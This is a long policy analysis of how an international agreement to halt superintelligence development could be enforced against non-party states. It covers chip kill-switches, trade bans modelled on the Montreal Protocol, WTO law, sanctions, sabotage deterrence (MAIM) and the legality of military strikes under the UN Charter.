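Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance. The article applies to declared clusters, so parties would have to require this feature in the chips they export if it is to cover sites in non-party states. Even then, a host state could cut the site's internet connection before the command to disable the chips arrived.

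A safer design would stop chips unless they received regular permission to continue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes circuits with a usage allowance that falls with each authorised computation. If the allowance lasted a week, the first 200 megawatts in the UAE could still perform about 1.4×10²⁶ operations after a seizure. To enforce a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the allowance would have to run out in less than 72 minutes, so even a short network failure could shut down an honest operator's chips.

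These mechanisms do not have working prototypes. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and widespread use would take another four. Scher and colleagues think that in one to two years parties could retrofit chips they already track, but a non-party would have to allow the work.

The host could also obtain the parameters of any model stored at the site unless the owner had protected them. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule formally removed an unenforced US licence requirement for exporting the parameters of some advanced models. An agreement would therefore need its own rule on which models companies may store in states outside it.

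The UAE has strong reasons not to seize foreign-owned clusters. It depends on American chips and software, its investment fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Emirati company Core42 is expanding a site in New York. A seizure would put all of these at risk. But these ties might restrain the UAE less in a war, or if it expected the parties to shut down its chips anyway.

War can also leave an owner unable to account for its chips. In September, six months after the attacks, Amazon said it could not restore access to data held only in one of its UAE zones. The MIRI draft's rule on certifying destroyed chips would not help, because a non-party would not have to let anyone in to check.

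## Trade penalties and rewards meant to bring states in

When a holdout state joins an agreement, its clusters enter the registry and its customs officers start enforcing the chip ban. Drafters therefore try to make membership worthwhile. Parties can refuse to trade with outsiders, and they can reserve certain benefits for members. Unlike sanctions, which punish a particular violator, these rules apply to every non-party, even one that has never trained a large model.

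### Certification and import bans

Most draft agreements would stop exports to non-parties. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a certification scheme that would also stop imports from non-parties. A few states could start the scheme by setting up an International AI Organization and agreeing on minimum standards.

One of the standards for certification would require a state to ban imports of goods that integrate AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Trager, Kreps and Harack's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the scheme, adds that a ban on exporting chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions could be a further standard. Since every member would have to apply the bans, each new member would enlarge the market that outsiders lose. A software company in an uncertified state might tolerate losing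 its customers in four countries, but it would press its government to adopt the standards if it lost them in forty.

The closest working model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering. It publishes a "grey list" of states that have weak controls but have promised to fix them by agreed deadlines and accepted closer monitoring (FATF 2026). Banks treat listed states as riskier, although the list does not order them to do anything. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, two economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that a listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. FATF has this influence because most of the world's large banks operate in its member states, so an AI organisation with a few founding members would start with much less influence.

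An import ban also works only on goods that officials can recognise as covered. If a carmaker used a chatbot to write its braking software, nobody at a port could tell. If members banned every good with AI somewhere in its supply chain, the result would be nearly a full embargo.

MIRI's technical governance team proposes a narrower ban, on AI services developed in non-party states. These are easier to identify, and parties can order app stores and cloud providers to drop them. The ban is meant to weaken corporate opposition to the agreement. Companies outside the agreement would avoid compliance costs and could undercut those inside it, so companies would lobby their governments not to join. Losing foreign customers would remove much of that advantage for a company in a small state, but less of it for one in a state with a huge home market, such as India.

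Certification would leave a large gap because Trager and his co-authors exclude AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. A state could hold a valid certificate while running a large military cluster that no outsider had examined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar military and national-security exemptions in laws across its sample, most clearly in the EU's AI Act.

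### The Montreal Protocol

Advocates of trade penalties usually cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 4 of the protocol, as amended in 1990, restricts trade with states that are not parties to it.

| Trade with non-parties | Rule | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Imports of CFCs | Ban | January 1990 |
| Exports of CFCs | Ban | January 1993 |
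| Imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators | Ban | May 1993 |
| Imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them | Parties considered a ban and judged it impractical | – |

The last row covered goods such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, which left almost no trace for a customs laboratory to find. Goods made with the help of AI pose the same problem.

Article 4 also lets parties trade normally with a non-party that meets the protocol's limits and submits data to prove it. The chip ban in the MIRI draft has no such exception.

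The bans threatened exporters most. South Korea, which had a growing refrigerator and electronics industry, joined in 1992 partly because its companies feared losing their foreign markets. The bans also discouraged chemical companies from moving CFC factories to non-parties, since the output would have had few legal buyers.

China and India objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage and were now asking poor ones to pay for expensive replacements. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing members the extra cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million set aside in case China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing members also got ten more years to meet the limits. Donors have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund.

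When the protocol took effect in January 1989, 29 states and the European Community had ratified it. About 150 states had joined by the mid-1990s, and every member of the United Nations had joined by 2009.

Researchers disagree about why. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade measures were decisive. They made staying out costly, and parties rarely had to use them because nearly every state joined. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that the cuts of the late 1980s were about what states would have made voluntarily.

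The availability of cheap substitutes supports the second view. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out and expected to sell the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion. The estimated benefits, mostly from skin cancers avoided over more than a century, were about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. By those estimates, the United States did not need a trade threat to act.

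The two explanations probably fit different states. Substitutes and health benefits explain why the rich producers cut their output, the fund explains why China and India joined, and the trade bans best explain why exporters like South Korea did. We cannot use the dates to separate these causes more precisely, because the substitutes, the fund and the bans all arrived within about five years of each other.

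AI has no close substitute. Parties could offer existing models and specialised systems, but a government that hopes for superintelligence would not regard these as equivalent. The AI industry is also much larger than the CFC industry was. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher contrasts a CFC market of around $10 billion a year with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion, though annual sales and a company's value are not directly comparable. He roughly estimates that the AI industry is about thirty times larger (one and a half orders of magnitude). He adds that governments do not yet agree that AI is dangerous in the way they agree that nuclear and chemical weapons are.

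### Whether trade law allows such measures

Nearly all states with significant AI industries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) requires members to treat one another's goods equally and forbids most bans on imports and exports. Parties to an AI agreement would therefore need an exception to impose trade penalties on WTO members outside it.

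Article XX of the GATT allows measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same situation or serve as disguised protectionism. The most relevant case is a dispute over shrimp, because it also involved certifying countries. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how it was applied, because the United States had negotiated seriously with only some countries and had demanded essentially its own rules. The United States then began to accept different rules that worked equally well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body approved the revised ban.

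A certification scheme open to every state has a reasonable chance of meeting that standard, at least if states can qualify with laws of their own design. The MIRI draft would be harder to defend because it denies chips to outsiders however well they regulate AI. Parties would also have to show that each ban was necessary, which is plausible for a model near the training ceiling but much less so for a photo-editing app from a non-party.

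Article XXI lets a state take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain circumstances, which include trade that supplies a military, war, and an "emergency in international relations". Chips that can train military AI fit the first fairly well. The emergency clause is narrower than its wording suggests. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of it against Ukraine because the two were in conflict, but held that panels may review such claims. In 2022 another panel rejected the American argument that the clause covered tariffs on steel and aluminium. Parties would struggle to describe their relations with a friendly non-party as an emergency.

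The United States has also weakened its own case. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy* describes American export controls as changing from a narrow security tool into a broader tool of trade policy. Bauerle Danzman (2026) recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* that the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in August 2025 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Having sold exceptions to its ban, the United States will have trouble convincing a panel that the ban is essential to its security.

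A ban on AI services would fall under a separate WTO agreement with similar exceptions. Many of a state's obligations under that agreement depend on which markets it has promised to open, so some parties could impose such a ban more easily than others.

An unfavourable WTO ruling might not matter much, because the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, and a losing state can block a ruling by appealing. CEPR's *Non-economic objectives, globalisation and multilateral trade cooperation* says that geopolitical conflict has kept the WTO from agreeing on limits for trade measures with non-economic aims. But UBS Center's *The Multilateral Trading System* finds that non-discrimination is still the foundation of world trade. A state that lost its markets could also retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

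WTO members could remove the legal doubt with a waiver. In 2003 they granted one for the Kimberley Process, a scheme against "conflict diamonds" whose participants trade rough diamonds only with each other. A waiver formally requires approval from three quarters of members, but they normally decide by consensus. If China stayed out of the AI agreement, it could prevent consensus by objecting.

### What drafts offer to members

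The main reward in the drafts is access to chips, which outsiders could not buy. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In MIRI's later, more specific post, members could use the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer parties would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs. The founding members would do most of the early monitoring, which would otherwise be a heavy burden for a small state with few intelligence staff.

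Other drafts make similar offers. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes giving signatories technical support in managing their AI systems. Belfield's proposed international agency would promote research and share benefits as well as monitor compliance. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (*Lawfare*, 2024) goes furthest by making benefit-sharing a duty. Its members, led by the United States and its allies, would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI with other states, and stopping non-members from undercutting either effort. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology.

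Hardware for small states would be fairly cheap. At 2025 prices, 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million, so giving that many to each of 100 states would cost $3.1 billion, less than donors have paid into the Multilateral Fund. But 1,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, so parties that handed over the chips would be spreading the means to break the MIRI ceiling. Offering internet access to clusters in party states would avoid this, although a government may value it less because the parties could cut off access.

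Access to AI models is a weaker reward. Anyone can already download many capable models, and a ceiling on training would limit how much members' new models could improve. Bilateral deals also reduce the value of joining. An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends that the United States use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". A state that had secured its supply through such a deal would gain little from getting the same chips through an agreement that also required inspections.

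Security assurances might attract states that fear a neighbour more than they want AI, but such promises have a poor record. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory and joined the NPT in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The MIRI draft does not specify what its offer of security would involve. After Ukraine's experience, a government would want a military commitment more binding than an assurance.

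### Complaints about the NPT's promise of peaceful technology

The preamble of the MIRI draft follows that of the NPT, which affirms that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. The MIRI draft describes parties only as "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI. Article IV of the NPT goes further than its preamble, recognising an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committing parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information.

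Many developing countries think the exporting states in the NPT have broken this promise. They complain that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts sales even to treaty members in good standing, and that its 2008 exception gave India, which never joined the treaty, much of what other states had joined to get. An AI agreement would invite the same complaint if its council made exceptions for large states that stayed outside it.

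The rewards have also been small. The International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation fund depends on voluntary contributions, with a target of around €90 million a year in the early 2020s. That is about €600,000 for each of the roughly 150 countries that receive help. Pakistan and other states outside the NPT can also receive this money as members of the agency, so it gives them no reason to join the treaty.

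The right to peaceful technology has caused a different problem with Iran, which argues that Article IV of the NPT entitles it to enrich uranium. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. A large AI cluster also has both peaceful and dangerous uses, and a "right" to one would make it harder to refuse chips to a member that other parties distrusted. The MIRI draft avoids this by offering supervised permission instead of a right. Governments that remember the NPT's broken promises may want a firmer guarantee before they sign.

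### Why states stay out of agreements that help them

A state can want an agreement to exist and still prefer not to join, because it benefits from members' restraint either way. In a 1994 paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett asked how many states would remain in a treaty with no outside enforcer. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

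An example using a standard version of his model has ten identical states that pollute a shared resource. Each unit of pollution that a state cuts is worth 1 to every state, and cutting q units costs that state q²/2. A state outside a treaty cuts 1 unit, because cutting a second would cost it more than it gained. Treaty members also count the benefits to each other, so each state in a treaty with k members cuts k units.

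| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With all ten states in the treaty, each gets 50, compared with 9.5 if nobody cooperates. But any one state could get 81.5 by leaving while the other nine kept cutting. States leave until three members remain, and in this version of the model the result would be the same even with 200 states in the world. Barrett found that larger treaties can be stable under other assumptions, but mainly when states gain little from cooperating.

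A training limit resembles this model if its purpose is to slow a race, since a state outside it benefits from the slowdown while remaining free to train. The resemblance is much weaker if a single superintelligence would kill everyone. No state could then profit by building one, and each would mainly need to know that the others had stopped too. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) discusses smallpox eradication as a similar case, in which failure in one place means failure for everyone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the assumption that pausing superintelligence runs against a state's self-interest. A government's beliefs about the danger may therefore affect its decision more than any tariff.

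William Nordhaus's "climate clubs" are the best-known way to bring in governments that do not share the fear behind an agreement. In a 2015 paper, he modelled 15 regions that could join a club with a common carbon price, whose members charged a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. With no tariff, the club dissolved. At a carbon price of $25 per ton, tariffs of a few percent were enough to bring in most regions. At $100 per ton, even a 10 percent tariff was not enough. Nordhaus concluded that modest penalties can hold together a club with modest obligations.

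His tariff would also avoid the problem of finding the AI inside a car, since it applies to every import. It would cost members relatively little, because governments collect revenue from a tariff but not from a ban. However, a halt to superintelligence research looks more like the $100 price than the $25 one, and heavier tariffs hurt the members too. *The implications of a democracies-only trade pact* (2025), from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), examined a bloc of democracies with 25 percent tariffs on everyone else. The average American tariff on dutiable imports would rise from 7.4 to 21.8 percent, which the ICC calculates would be a shock three times as large as the Smoot-Hawley tariffs of 1930, though the ICC represents companies that depend on open trade.

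### A worked example of the tipping point

The choice facing an outsider can be written as a simple condition. A state joins when:

C × s > B − J

C is the cost to the state if every other country excludes it, and s is the members' share of the supply or trade the state needs. B is what the state gains by staying out, and J is its reward for joining. The numbers below are invented and could stand for billions of dollars a year.

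| Case | C | B | J | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Larger reward | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Exclusion hurts half as much | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Twice as much to gain outside | 10 | 12 | 1 | 1.1 |

In the starting case, the state joins only once members control more than half of the trade it needs, a tipping point of 0.5. In the last case, it stays out however many others join, because joining would harm it more than if every other state refused to trade with it.

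Each state that joins raises s, the members' share of trade, for those still outside. Suppose the members have 45 percent of the trade, so a state in the starting case stays out. Another state, with 10 percent of the trade, gains only 5 from staying out, so its tipping point is 0.4 and it joins. The members' share rises to 55 percent, and the first state now joins too. Early rewards therefore work best on states that are nearly willing to join and trade a lot.

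The founders, by contrast, bear the cost of the bans while s is still low. A treaty can avoid this by taking effect only after enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by states that accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls. Miotti's treaty would take effect with two states of any size, so it would not protect its founders in this way.

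The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to s. This is reasonable for export markets, because a state that loses half its customers loses roughly half its sales. It is too optimistic for chips, because the harm may stay near zero as long as one large seller remains outside the agreement.

### The threat to throttle trade with China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China, the most important potential holdout, will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore think the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade so that China agrees to a pace of AI development that binds both countries. They wrote in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of frontier AI.

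This threat has limited force if the United States makes it alone. In 2024 the United States bought about 15 percent of China's exports. With the invented numbers of the starting case, C × s is 10 × 0.15, or 1.5, far below the 5 needed. The European Union, Japan and South Korea together bought a little over 20 percent. If they joined the threat, C × s would rise to almost 4, still too low. The real values of C and B are unknown, but the calculation shows how much the threat depends on other countries taking part. McFaul similarly argues in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that the United States depends less on China's economy than China does on the world's.

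Washington has already used much of the leverage that chips gave it, because it cannot threaten to withhold chips it already refuses to sell. It could offer to sell more, which would raise J, but Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying them. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that Chinese companies nevertheless ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Access to American chips is apparently worth more to these companies than to China's leaders, who want a domestic chip industry.

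A threat also has to be believable, and China can retaliate. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and motors, and it restricted their export during the trade war of 2025. The retaliation was effective and Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) describes the later loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington fears disrupted trade. According to McFaul, full decoupling would cost the American economy more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. A president would accept that loss only if he thought uncontrolled AI was worse, and Beijing would consider this when deciding whether to believe the threat.

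Goldstein and Salib expect Chinese leaders to reject permanent inferiority to the United States. A common ceiling in FLOP would allow both countries the same largest training run, but Chinese leaders could still see it as locking in that inferiority, because the United States would have about seven times as much compute for running the finished models. A deal that also narrowed the gap in total compute would reduce the pressure needed to get China to join, though Washington would find it much harder to accept.

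### A coalition of middle powers

In 2025, Alex Amadori and co-authors proposed that middle powers themselves put pressure on the United States as well as China. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. The penalties would increase if a non-member moved closer to superintelligence. All members would act together so that a superpower could not easily single one out for retaliation. The proposal is meant to bring states into a verification system like the one in the MIRI draft.

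The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both the world's GDP and its population. Until then, signing would place little burden on a state. As more states joined, trade with members would become harder to give up. Amadori and his co-authors hope that one superpower will eventually join to isolate the other.

The GDP condition is fairly easy to meet, since the European Union and Japan together have about a fifth of world GDP. But they have only about 7 percent of the world's population, and adding Britain, Canada and South Korea would raise that to around 9 percent. The coalition would therefore need India, or several other large developing countries such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. These countries would probably ask for rewards on the scale of the Multilateral Fund, and the coalition could not offer them many chips.

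A coalition with a fifth of world GDP (s = 0.2) would have little general leverage, because the cost of full exclusion in the starting case would have to exceed 25 instead of 10. It would have much more leverage in the chip supply chain, where Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control steps that neither superpower can replace quickly. If those four joined and refused to sell to the United States, American companies could keep using the chips they had but would soon run short of new ones.

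The same four states would find it very hard to carry out this threat. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California. Washington could approach each government separately, offering one an exemption and threatening to withdraw military protection from another. Heavy penalties for defecting might keep members in the agreement once it was in force, but Washington would start pressuring them while they were still deciding whether to sign.

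The research organisation Forethought gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States needs its allies to stay ahead of China, so it argues that middle powers should help the United States and bargain for a share of the results. They would use the same leverage over chips but ask for less, which would provoke less retaliation. But this approach assumes that the United States can control what it builds and will keep its promises when it no longer needs their help. A government that doubts the United States can control superintelligence has little reason to bargain for a share.

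Timing also limits what the coalition could achieve. If leaders in Washington or Beijing believed that superintelligence was two years away and would give them a decisive advantage, they might accept even a severe loss of trade. The coalition would have its best chance while those leaders still thought superintelligence was distant or doubtful, but voters in the member states would also be least willing to pay for the bans then.

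## Sanctions, sabotage and force against a non-party's cluster

Trade penalties usually take years to work, but if parties find a cluster that may be training a forbidden model, they may have only days to act. Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues covers such cases, starting with sanctions and ending with protective actions, which can include military strikes.

### Article XII of the MIRI draft

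A party may take protective action if there is "credible evidence" that a state or another actor is developing superintelligence or imminently intends to. The draft presumes that anyone training above its limits has this aim, so evidence of a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. An unregistered cluster alone probably would not be enough, because the trigger is an activity rather than the possession of chips.

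The draft neither defines credible evidence nor requires anyone to assess it before a party acts. The Executive Council can recommend protective actions, but a party can act without its approval. An accused party has a procedure for defending itself. It must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and the drafters hope other parties will wait for the council's ruling. An accused non-party has no such procedure and would have to rely on ordinary diplomacy.

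Article XII treats force as a last resort. Parties should first try trade restrictions or other economic sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip these steps in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, that exception would cover most large clusters, since 10,000 H100s can complete a run of that size in 28 hours.

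Parties may then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or destroy the hardware by military means. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and parties must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical". They may not use it to gain territory or resources, or to overthrow a government. The draft bans permanent but not temporary occupation. The acting party must also publish a statement of the action's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.

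A protective action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, when the owner has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or when the acting party decides that the threat has passed. The first two conditions would be hard to confirm in a state that refuses inspectors, so the acting party would usually decide for itself when to stop.

The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can call for sanctions against a party that misused the article. The United States and China must both agree to a finding of misuse, so each can block one against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published online with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council that decided by majority. The permanent members of the Security Council held only five seats, so a great power that attacked without good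 reason could be outvoted. The later council can decide faster, but it has little control over the two states most able to use force.

Parties also promise not to treat measured protective actions as provocations or retaliate against them. A non-party and its allies outside the agreement have made no such promise. Alliances could also divide the parties. If Japan stayed out and China bombed a Japanese data centre, the United States would be obliged to help defend Japan under their 1960 security treaty, but Article XII would oblige it not to treat China's attack as aggression.

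### How quickly sanctions work

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test. Scher and colleagues cite these sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. By the end of 2017, the Council had banned most North Korean exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and capped the country's fuel imports. North Korea's exports fell by more than 80 percent in 2018.

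North Korea nevertheless tested five more nuclear devices by 2017, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that it had around 50 warheads. China, which accounts for most of its trade, enforced the sanctions unevenly. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. The sanctions made the weapons much more expensive, but the government accepted the expense because it thought its survival depended on the weapons.

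Sanctions on Iran had a better result. In 2015, more than eight years after the UN first imposed sanctions in 2006, Iran agreed to give up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and two thirds of its installed centrifuges in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018.

Sanctions can work much faster on a company that depends on foreign suppliers. In April 2018, the United States barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE. Within a month ZTE had stopped its main operations, and it later paid a $1 billion fine to have the ban lifted. ZTE needed a constant supply of parts, whereas a cluster can finish a training run with the chips it already has.

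### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Even without an agreement, states could also threaten to sabotage dangerous AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that losing control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disrupt the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none should openly try to build superintelligence first.

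The measures threatened under MAIM escalate from covert interference with training runs to overt cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the victim would retaliate, but MAIM depends on acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They point out that the risk of sabotage might deter a state even if it could never prove who was responsible.

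Such threats may arise by default if governments reach no agreement, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely this is to restrain the United States. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it sabotages American projects enough to delay them by at least six months at 60 percent. He gives another 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down:

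0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one researcher's guesses, and the calculation treats them as largely independent. They also concern two nuclear powers, whereas many holdouts would be much weaker than the states threatening them.

### Detection, thresholds and escalation

Critics of MAIM doubt that states can watch each other's AI projects closely enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres misses advances in algorithms. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, although they had watched Chinese AI for years. Arnold also argues that uncertainty could create pressure to strike first, because each side has a reason to attack early if it expects the other to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough.

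Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous, but they attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence rather than to their proposal. They want states to agree on inspections and discuss which activities they would not tolerate. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the MIRI draft, argues that this is circular, because a state is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but cannot tell when to carry out the threat without inspections.

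The threshold for sabotage is also disputed. Hendrycks and Khoja would set it at the point where large numbers of AI systems do AI research without human direction. They say that in most projections, rivals would have months or years to respond after that point. Abecassis thinks this leaves too little margin for error. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

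Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague thresholds can still deter. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals could have other reasons not to attack the grid in peacetime.

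A ceiling in FLOP is precise, but parties cannot see how much computation a non-party's cluster has done. Abecassis recommends setting the threshold earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because both are easier to monitor. The existence of a non-party's cluster would then be the reason for an attack, whatever its owner was using it for.

Critics also expect sabotage to delay projects rather than stop them, because developers who notice interference can return to a saved version of the model and continue. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, and he had not yet seen this halt development. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful in itself, and that a state that spends money protecting its projects against attack has less for research. However, *Against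 racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, states could threaten only missile strikes, and that this situation would be dangerously unstable.

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also warns that if each side threatened to start a war over ambiguous conditions, both would be constantly close to war. This warning builds on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary he wrote with two colleagues at the research organisation RAND.

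This objection is weaker if the United States and China act together against a small holdout, which may have only a few large sites and no way to strike back at either. The detection problem gets worse, however, because smaller clusters are harder to find.

A non-party could also protect itself in ways that RAND researchers recommend to the United States. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, so that nobody expects a first strike to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the American AI industry more resilient. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM would want the opposite, with data centres in remote places and cybersecurity below the highest level, but a non-party would have little reason to make itself easier to attack.

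### Whether international law permits an attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The two accepted exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". The prohibition protects every UN member, including those that stay out of an AI agreement.

The legality of Article XII's measures against a non-party therefore varies widely:

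| Measure | Legal position without Security Council authorisation |
|---|---|
| Visa bans | Generally lawful |
| Trade restrictions | Lawful unless a trade agreement forbids them |
| Freezing a state's assets | Disputed, especially for central bank reserves |
| Cyber sabotage | Depends on the damage, and destructive attacks may count as force |
| Seizing or bombing chips on the state's territory | Unlawful unless it qualifies as self-defence |

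Scher and colleagues base Article XII on self-defence, which they say may require acting before an attack. Lawyers have argued about this since 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that such an act could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many Western governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack on roughly these terms. Others read Article 51 of the UN Charter literally and accept self-defence only once an attack has begun.

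It would be hard to show that a training run meets either test. The owner may not intend to attack anyone, and the finished model may turn out to be harmless. If parties followed Abecassis's advice and acted when chips were being gathered in one place, they would have more time but an even weaker claim that an attack was imminent.

The argument for an exception is based on the scale of the danger. The usual rule assumes that a state can wait until an attack is close and still defend itself. If a superintelligence could kill everyone, and nobody could stop it once it existed, the last chance for self-defence would come before its owner finished building it. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, gave this reasoning some support in 2012 when he proposed that states judging whether an attack is imminent should consider its probable scale and whether they will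 have another chance to prevent it.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake.

Neither source goes as far as Article XII. Bethlehem was writing about planned attacks by terrorist groups, and the court was considering a state already entitled to defend itself. Experts also disagree about the probability of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. That is a strong reason for an agreement, but it does not make a training run an armed attack. In 2004 a UN panel considered preventive force against distant threats and concluded that allowing one state to use it would mean allowing every state to do so. If such force were allowed, a non-party that feared American AI could also bomb data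 centres in Texas.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change. They argue that a bid for total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotaging it would be self-defence. The RAND critics call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Governments might eventually accept the self-defence argument, but an agreement alone cannot bring that about. Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' Charter duties override their duties under any other treaty. Most lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that any treaty conflicting with it is void.

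An attack would therefore remain unlawful, so the target could claim self-defence if it fought back and could ask other states for help.

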